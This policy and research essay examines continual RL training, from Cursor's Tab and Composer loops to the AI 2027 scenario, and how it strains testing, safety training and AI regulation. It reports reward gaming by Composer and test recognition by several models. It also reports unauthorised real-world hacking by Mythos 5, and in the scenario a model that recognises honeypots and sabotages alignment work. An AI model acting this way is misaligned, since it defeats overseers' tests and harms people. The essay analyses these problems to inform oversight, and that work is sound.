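Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets a lot of feedback. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how they use accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model.

In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected score is

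0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Nobody has to label data, because programmers accept or reject suggestions as they work.

Cursor updates the model often because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on suggestions made by the current weights. After each update, the existing suggestions come from a slightly different model, so the company deploys the new checkpoint and collects new ones. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

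Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a much wider job that can include reading files, running commands and changing several parts of a program. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for it, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts their responses into scores and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for significant loss of ability and deploys it if the results look good. The cycle takes about five hours.

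Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The retrained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These effects are modest, but they were measured on real work, and a small improvement every few hours could add up. The published figures don't show whether the gains accumulated over many months, or whether skills outside Cursor's tests got worse.

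The loop also reinforced some unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Since these examples never earned a bad score, Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the scoring. An engineer who runs such a loop for months has to keep checking the scoring as well as the model.

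Cursor has gone further than *AI 2027* in one respect, because Composer learns from Cursor's customers, whereas the scenario mentions no customer data in Agent-2's updates. But Composer doesn't get to know individual customers the way Patel's editors got to know him. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy and needs large batches, so a lesson has to show up across many users before it reliably changes the model. They are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would have less data to learn from but would suit each organisation's habits better.

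Composer is also more specialised than Agent-2. According to Sequoia Capital, Cursor began with an open model and trained it further for software engineering in its own editor. It would hardly matter if such a product forgot how to write poetry or discuss medieval history. OpenBrain needs its model to keep every skill that might help with AI research, so Cursor's success is encouraging, but OpenBrain's problem is harder.

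### What happens inside the largest AI companies?

Most large models change much less often than the Tab model. Jackson and colleagues write that most models from other providers train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and reach users in named releases every few months. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as "largely static" after deployment.

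Outsiders know less about the models that companies use internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although no system there yet designs its own successor without human help. An agent with frozen weights can write code for the next model, run experiments and check results. The available accounts don't establish whether its developer also trains on records of that work. A company could be updating an internal model daily, as in *AI 2027*, while the public sees only the usual series of releases.

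The best outside evidence on AI's contribution is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

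The central measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

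METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, that share would imply a rate of about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. METR considered the share very uncertain and thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

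According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

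Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The comparison with the scenario is loose, however. In the scenario, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, while METR measured how fast finished models improved on tests, and a company could double one rate without doubling the other.

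METR's findings are not evidence that Anthropic runs a daily training loop. The public record shows both frequent updating and faster research by 2026, but at different companies, and the one making frequent updates builds coding tools.

The table compares Agent-2's loop with Cursor's and with the usual practice for large models.

| | Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | Cursor's Tab model | Cursor's Composer | Most large general models |
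|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update interval | every day | 1.5 to 2 hours | as little as five hours | named releases every few months, sometimes with further training in between |
| Data source | synthetic data, recordings of human work and set tasks | programmers' responses to its suggestions | users' interactions with the current checkpoint | mainly fixed datasets and work by paid labellers |
| Scoring | mostly automatic tests and judgements by AI models | accepted or rejected suggestions | signals from users' responses, including what happens to its edits | human comparisons and automatic checks |
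| Scope | a general agent used mainly for AI research | predicting the next edit | software engineering inside Cursor | a wide range of tasks for many kinds of user |

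## What can be tested before deployment if training never ends?

A developer that never stops training its model can still test any version as thoroughly as it would test a finished model. It saves a checkpoint and tests that frozen copy while training continues. The results apply to the frozen copy and may not hold for the version in use two weeks later.

### The inference behind a test

Testers observe a model for a few days or weeks and draw a conclusion about how it will behave in use. This inference needs three assumptions:

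1. The model in use has the same weights as the tested one.
2. It has the same stored memory, tools and permissions, or any differences don't affect its conduct.
3. It behaves in tests as it does in real work.

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a tester samples from *p*(· | *z*_test, *x*) on test inputs to learn about *p*(· | *z*_use, *x*) on real ones, where *z* is the model's internal state and *x* is the input. The first two assumptions make the two internal states equivalent, and the third makes the inputs comparable. The conclusion is also of little use unless the tester reaches it before the model can do harm.

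The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the problem for government testing. A government institute tests a developer's model M and writes a report, and the developer then releases M. If the model learns during use, people are soon using M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model in use.

### Fourteen updates later

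Suppose OpenBrain freezes a copy of Agent-2 on 1 February and tests it for two weeks. By the time the results arrive, the working copies have had 14 daily updates. OpenBrain can use either the two-week-old version it tested or the newest version, which it hasn't tested.

It could instead run a shorter set of tests every day. The cost depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%:

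*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

The behaviour must not appear in any of the 30,000 trials, and repeating them daily takes about 11 million trials a year. That is practical if each trial is a short question. But if each trial occupies one copy for a whole day, the tests would take up 30,000 of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 that OpenBrain runs in March 2027. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 opportunities would still matter to OpenBrain, because it would happen about 20 times a day if each of the 200,000 copies had one opportunity a day.

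Spreading the trials over two weeks reduces the daily number to about 2,140. If no trial fails, the results rule out an average failure rate above 1 in 10,000 across the 14 versions. For the newest version alone, its 2,140 trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 700.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would produce three or four a year on average. If OpenBrain ran a hundred such tests for different behaviours, it would get about one false alarm a day, and its staff would have to investigate each one or start ignoring them.

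Discarding every update that fails a test and retraining until one passes creates another problem, because it selects updates for passing the test even if no test question ever entered the training data. Suppose OpenBrain's test catches 95% of bad updates, but a fault in the training data makes every update bad. If the results are independent, there is a 51% chance that a bad update passes within 14 attempts.

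In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she updated in 2026, Stephanie Chan warns that models may overfit to tests that developers run repeatedly. She also considers current tests too expensive to run continually. How serious these problems are depends on the number of models and how often they change. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year. OpenBrain's problem is easier because it has one central model, with 365 versions a year.

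Infrequent tests can miss temporary failures. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) measured image-recognition networks after every training step and found sudden, severe drops in performance just after a new task began. In OpenBrain's loop, a drop like that would matter only if it lasted until the next day's update, when the working copies load the new weights.

### The same weights with a different memory

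If the agent keeps adding to its stored memory, freezing the weights satisfies the first assumption but not the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an agent's tools, its permissions and particular facts it knows, such as a memorised access key, can affect how it behaves in specific situations. An agent that has never seen the password to the payroll system can't misuse it in a test, but six months later its memory may contain the password and notes on which manager approves payments without reading them.

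Testers could give the agent an invented memory. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn on the job, it is possible to create one as large as a real memory bank. It would be much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work, such as when an early mistake leads to a workaround that becomes a habit.

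Testing the weights with a copy of a real memory bank would be more realistic, but the bank has to exist first. A developer can therefore run this test on an agent that has been working for six months, but not on a new one before release. Plain-text memory makes testing easier because people can read it and delete parts of it, which they couldn't easily do with Agent-3's vectors.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team sets up honeypots, which are staged temptations such as an offer to help Agent-3 escape to an unmonitored computer. The researchers can erase the agent's memory and repeat the test the next day. But the copies doing OpenBrain's research keep their memories, so they may not behave like the copies that were tested.

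### When the model is already at work

Testing a model before release protects the public from dangers that begin with release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that even before release, someone can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model can pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Training is also harder to reverse than release, because a company that withdraws a public model still has weights that thieves can steal.

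METR wanted companies to keep testing models before deployment, but also to forecast a model's abilities before training it. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before using a model widely inside the company. Continuous training makes these checks harder to schedule, because the model may already be in use when it acquires a dangerous ability.

OpenBrain's tests of Agent-2 in January 2027 find that if the model escaped, it could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. They don't establish whether it would want to. The finding about its abilities should stay valid for some time, because further training usually adds to such abilities. A finding that Agent-2 couldn't copy itself might have been out of date within weeks.

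The safety team starts trying to align Agent-3 in April, when it is already writing OpenBrain's code. Its strengths and weaknesses become clear only after months of testing. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones. On philosophical questions, it still tells people what they want to hear. People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. If checking one day's work takes three days, they will have checked only ten days' work after a month, so human testers would fall behind even if the weights never changed.

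The release of Agent-3-mini in July more closely follows the usual order of testing before release. OpenBrain gives the smaller model to outside testers a week before releasing it. One tester trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and it then appears frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The model's safeguards are very hard to bypass through prompting, which offers some protection as long as its weights stay on OpenBrain's servers. Freezing a model for testing doesn't help much if the testers get only a week and the company can ignore what they find. The more capable Agent-3 has been working inside OpenBrain since March.

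### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers have usually been able to do safety training last, so no later training could undo it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage". With daily updates, safety training is followed the next day by more training on other tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights a model uses to refuse harmful requests are not separate from those it uses for its work. Training on the work can therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests.

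*AI 2027* departs from the usual order of training even before Agent-4's mixed training. Agent-3 is trained in good conduct first and then learns to carry out long tasks, which gradually distorts what it learned about good conduct.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text also offers less protection if a model keeps learning, because the model may encounter the material later. An attacker could supply the material a little at a time, which is harder to detect than a single harmful dataset. This danger is greater for a model that learns from customers than for Agent-2, whose training data OpenBrain chooses.

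The developer could add some safety training to every update. Chan argues that the reinforcement learning developers use to align models is too large and expensive to repeat, but OpenBrain is already paying for nearly continuous reinforcement learning and could include training for good conduct. Suppose each day's work lowers the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by one percentage point, and the safety training then restores half of the total loss. After a month, the rate would be about one point below its starting level, instead of 30 points below. But the safety training might restore only the kinds of refusal it covers, and a test right after it would measure the refusal rate at its highest.

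### Models that recognise tests

The third assumption, that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, can fail even if the model doesn't change. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses records of tests and real use to measure how well models tell the two apart.

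Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

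Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected recognising that it was being tested to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

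Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, the opposite of what testers fear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that a model behaves a bit worse in real use.

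Models can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat this behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

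Continuous reinforcement learning could make a model more likely to recognize tests, because it spends most of its training in scored environments and may learn what they look like. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". The increase is consistent with this worry, but comparing different models doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

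In AI 2027, OpenBrain's honeypots are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's normal work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. OpenBrain learns more from a test that is harder to game. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment research. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to sabotage the work.

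### Testing the whole path

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox:

1. Testers give a copy of the system a long series of tasks and feedback, some of it from simulated users who react to what the system does.
2. The system learns from this experience as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the testers switch off its learning and measure its abilities and conduct.
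4. They repeat the process with different experiences, including some that an attacker might choose.

If testers simulated 1,000 six-month deployments of an office assistant, and 20 ended with the assistant willing to help with fraud, they would estimate the risk at 2%. They could also use the records to train a program that predicts a system's later conduct from its present state and upcoming tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early version that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a session.

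Forecasts can fail if small differences grow. Suppose the difference between two copies follows

δ(*t*) = δ(0) × e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every week, a gap of 0.1 percentage points in some measure of conduct passes 10 points in less than seven weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Weather forecasters face the same limit.

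A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns, and all the simulated careers might lead to the same harmless one. Even a large number of good careers couldn't rule out a bad pattern, though a single bad career would prove that one exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows how common these problems are, and that developers could design systems to avoid them. A learning rule could, for example, make differences between copies shrink over time, or the system could stop learning once forecasts become unreliable.

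A more basic problem with the sandbox is that a full-size simulation of OpenBrain's next month of training would use about as much computing power as the training itself, and OpenBrain would want to use the resulting model. A smaller simulation would use less computing power, but OpenBrain would then have to assume that the large model changes in the same way.

### Scheduled checkpoints and triggered retests

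The simplest remedy is to keep the working copies on the last tested checkpoint while training continues. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will do something similar with public releases, publishing snapshots of an internal model as often as they can test them thoroughly. The first assumption then holds again for everyone who uses the snapshot. The newest weights would still be untested inside the company, where someone could steal or misuse them.

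As with monthly releases, the same delay sets the working agents back further as research speeds up. A two-week test sets them back six weeks of ordinary progress in January 2027 and about two years of it in September.

A developer could also repeat the full tests only when a smaller check shows that the model has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state and automatically retesting it when it exceeds them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a way to measure such drift. It uses 30 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than its task requires, each asked in six wordings. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model to see how much the results varied by chance. The smallest change the method could reliably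 detect in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering and between 6.5 and 8 points with reasoning off.

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. If the model drifted by 0.1 points a day, a 30-question test would never catch the drift by comparing each version with the previous day's. That would take about 27,000 questions. The same 30 questions would reveal the drift after about a month if each version were compared with the last fully tested one. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, likewise scores each update against the version the developer first deployed. It also counts the individual cases that get worse, which an average could hide.

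Rare behaviours are harder to catch by measuring how far a model has drifted from the tested version. One measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged here over the tested version's answers. If a model that refused 99% of harmful requests now refuses 90%, the divergence on those requests rises by about 0.07. A new behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers adds only 0.0001, so a trigger sensitive enough to catch it would probably go off after every update.

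Checks that take less work might help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each update whether the parts of the network that produce refusals are still intact, though it says the tools for this don't exist yet. Chan suggests checking relationships that should hold even if the right answer changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The Fable 5.2 experiment was a check of this kind, since one line about a benchmark shouldn't affect whether a model cheats.

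All of this may be unnecessary if a day's training hardly changes the model's behavior. Kaplan's results give this some support. After training on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to 96.6% of the questions about power and resources, up from 95.6%. But its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 78.6%. That drop could be chance, because the test had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more. Training on harmful advice changed the model much more, but most of the change didn't show in its answers when reasoning was on, so Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without reasoning.

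Retesting a few sensitive behaviours might be enough for an update as small as Kaplan's, but OpenBrain's updates are much larger. Dean forecasts that training Agent-3 will take an average of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a day, more than twice the total that *AI 2027* gives for training GPT-4.

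## How do safety frameworks and laws treat a model that keeps changing?

Most AI safety rules require an assessment at a specific event, usually the release of a new model. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and never releases it, so the model can improve for months without triggering an assessment under such rules. Rules that cover internal use or require regularly scheduled assessments suit such a model better.

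As with tests for drift, whether a rule requires a new assessment depends on which earlier version it compares the model with. Suppose a rule requires one when a model gets 20% better at a hacking test, and each daily update improves the model's score by 0.5%. The model would need a new assessment after 37 days if the rule compares it with the last assessed version, but would never need one if the rule compares it with the previous day's version.

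### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so daily updates add to it. Agent-2's training uses 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 200 times the threshold.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying means making the model available to a third party. As long as Agent-2 stays inside OpenBrain, no update requires a report, however much the model has changed.

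Other parts of the law do cover internal use. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of company policies and related laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This reporting duty suits Agent-2 well because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding which update made a new model.

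SB 53 leaves it to each developer to explain when a modification is substantial. OpenBrain could promise to compare each version with the last one it reported on, so that several small changes could together count as substantial, or it could choose a weaker test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the month Agent-2 begins its daily updates in the story. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also ties transparency reports to a model's release. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Incident reports are useful for a changing model because they apply whichever version caused the harm, but they come only after the incident.

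### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. These duties probably wouldn't apply to Agent-2 while OpenBrain kept it in-house, though the Act's preamble is ambiguous. It exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

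Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same company does to it afterwards counts as part of that model. A year of daily updates would therefore produce no new models. *AI 2027* gives two accounts of Agent-4's origin, which would lead to different legal results. Agent-4 would be a new model if OpenBrain trained it from scratch, but if it is a copy of Agent-3 with more training, it would legally still be Agent-3, even though it has become better at AI research than any human.

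Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to do a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. They also agree to update it if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has changed its abilities. They judge this against the case they last made, so several small changes can together require an update. For the most capable models on the market, they normally send an updated report at least every six months.

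The Code also requires lighter tests during development, at points the company sets by time, computing power or stage of training. A company could schedule these tests for a model it trains continuously. But OpenBrain has no plans to sell Agent-2 in Europe, so it could argue that the Code doesn't apply.

### The companies' own frameworks

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the end of 2025, had the clearest rule for gradual change. It required Anthropic to fully assess a model that had become "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

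If an ordinary year of algorithmic progress triples effective compute, a fourfold increase takes about 1.26 years of ordinary progress. OpenBrain makes that much progress in about 38 days in June 2027 and about nine days in September. The fourfold rule would require tests often enough to match the pace of research, but OpenBrain might not finish them in time, since its safety team needs months to test Agent-3. The six-month limit alone would be nearly useless by September, when six months at that pace would bring about 26 years' worth of progress.

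In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one built around Risk Reports, due every three to six months. The reports also cover risks from the company's internal use of AI for research. A fixed schedule avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, but it has the same weakness as the six-month limit.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new and updated deployments that might reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. It includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A steady gain of 0.5% a day wouldn't be unexpected, even if the total after a year was huge, so OpenAI would have to rely on the danger thresholds to catch it.

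OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in about four weeks and sustains that pace for several months. To apply this test, OpenBrain would first have to decide how much progress counts as a generation.

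Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for new tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.0, from September 2025, instead requires a risk assessment for a new model's first external release, and another if a later version is materially more capable. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use once a model reaches certain thresholds in machine learning research.

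The table applies these rules to Agent-2.

| Rule | Covers purely internal use? | Effect of one small update | Baseline for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency reports | no | none without release | the developer sets it |
| SB 53, summaries of internal risk | yes | none, due every three months | none needed |
| EU Code of Practice | doubtful if the model isn't meant for the EU market | new assessment if the safety case no longer holds | the last safety case |
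| Anthropic, version 2.2 | yes, since the trigger is ability | new assessment if it completes a fourfold increase | the last fully assessed model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | yes, for significant agents | new assessment if it may cross a threshold or brings a surprising gain | fixed thresholds and existing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | large-scale use, above research thresholds | new assessment if the gain is material | earlier versions |

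### OpenBrain's promise to Britain

California's SB 53 defines deployment much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so it keeps its promise to share models with Britain before deployment without sharing Agent-2 or Agent-3. Under SB 53, however, it would at least have had to send regular summaries of its assessments to a state office.

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the American AI Safety Institute because it wants to stay on good terms with the US government, the only body that could stop the company. OpenBrain does not share information about the model with Britain, which has no such power.

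Changing "deployment" to "internal deployment" would fix only part of this. Britain would receive Agent-2 once, when OpenBrain first used it internally, and could then go months without seeing a later version. A better promise would require OpenBrain to share the current weights every month, and sooner if the model became much more capable than the last version Britain had seen.

### Approving changes in advance

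The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve changes to medical software before the company makes them. Normally, a company has to return to the FDA if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has also allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A list of the changes the company intends to make.
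2. The method for each change, including how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and the plan allows retraining on scans from a new type of machine. The company can release the retrained version only if it finds at least 95% of strokes and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy patients. Otherwise, the company has to keep the old version. Teaching the program to find tumours as well would need a new application, because that is a new use.

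The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on sale. If the provider described a change in its original assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification.

OpenBrain could write a plan like this for Agent-2. It might update the working copies only if the new version still passed a fixed set of conduct tests, and otherwise return them to the previous checkpoint. But a stroke program does one task, and doctors can find out whether a patient had a stroke. OpenBrain can't list all of Agent-2's tasks beforehand, because it keeps adding more to give the model new abilities. Agent-4 also behaves better when it recognises a test, which a stroke program doesn't do. And while the FDA controls whether a company may sell its device, OpenBrain can profit from Agent-2 without selling it.

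### Should governments wait?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues against locking in safety regulation now. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then deploys it. He asks what happens to those checks if the model changes every day based on millions of sessions of work. He thinks a law written today could entrench an outdated and possibly harmful approach, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. If governments want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies to a single check before deployment.

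Patel also expects continual learning to make companies release their best models earlier. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from customers, a delay like that would mean four months of lost learning, and a competitor that released a weaker model sooner might catch up. Earlier releases would shorten the period of secret internal use that causes the trouble in *AI 2027*, but they would also leave less time for testing.

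He is right to object to a single check before deployment, but that isn't a good reason to wait, because a legislature could require quarterly inspections now. SB 53's regular summaries are already a weak version of them. Inspections would also need a trigger based on ability, because at OpenBrain's September pace, three months would bring about 13 years' worth of algorithmic progress.

Waiting to legislate is also risky. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In AI 2027, Agent-4 appears only eight months after Agent-2 starts receiving daily updates. A legislature that waited to see how daily training worked would probably still be drafting its law when Agent-4 arrived.

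Lawmakers can also reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doesn't think liability is enough on its own. A court can hold a company liable without deciding whether updated weights count as a new model, but liability is much less useful against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

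### A 60-day wait for a model that never finishes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law based on five principles. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), one of them is that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or begin using it internally. For Agent-2, that might mean one assessment in April 2026 and another in January 2027, with none required for the daily updates that follow.

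Another principle is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a version that covers the first 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers it hopelessly inadequate. Six more generations of models would mean 84 days of waiting in total. A company that trained one model continuously and declared no new generations might never have to wait.

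If the law treated every update as a new model, OpenBrain's research agents would have to run on weights at least 60 days old. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because each day's version of Agent-2 produces the attempts that train the next one. A strict rule against using a new model to improve its successor would stop this ordinary method of training. If the law exempted a model's own training, most of Agent-2's daily loop would be exempt, and the 60-day wait would apply only to the copies doing research.

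*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by Lifland and Dean of *AI 2027* (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026), defines the delay in months rather than model generations. In one version, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least *X* months old. In the second, the model may be no more capable than those the company had trained *X* months earlier. The second version prevents a company from getting around the rule by giving an old model new tools. It requires a good measure of capability, but nobody has to decide when training ended.

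At OpenBrain's September pace, a 60-day lag would leave its research agents more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress behind. But the wait would also keep research from speeding up so much, and forecasts of the total delay are modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His forecasting model assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

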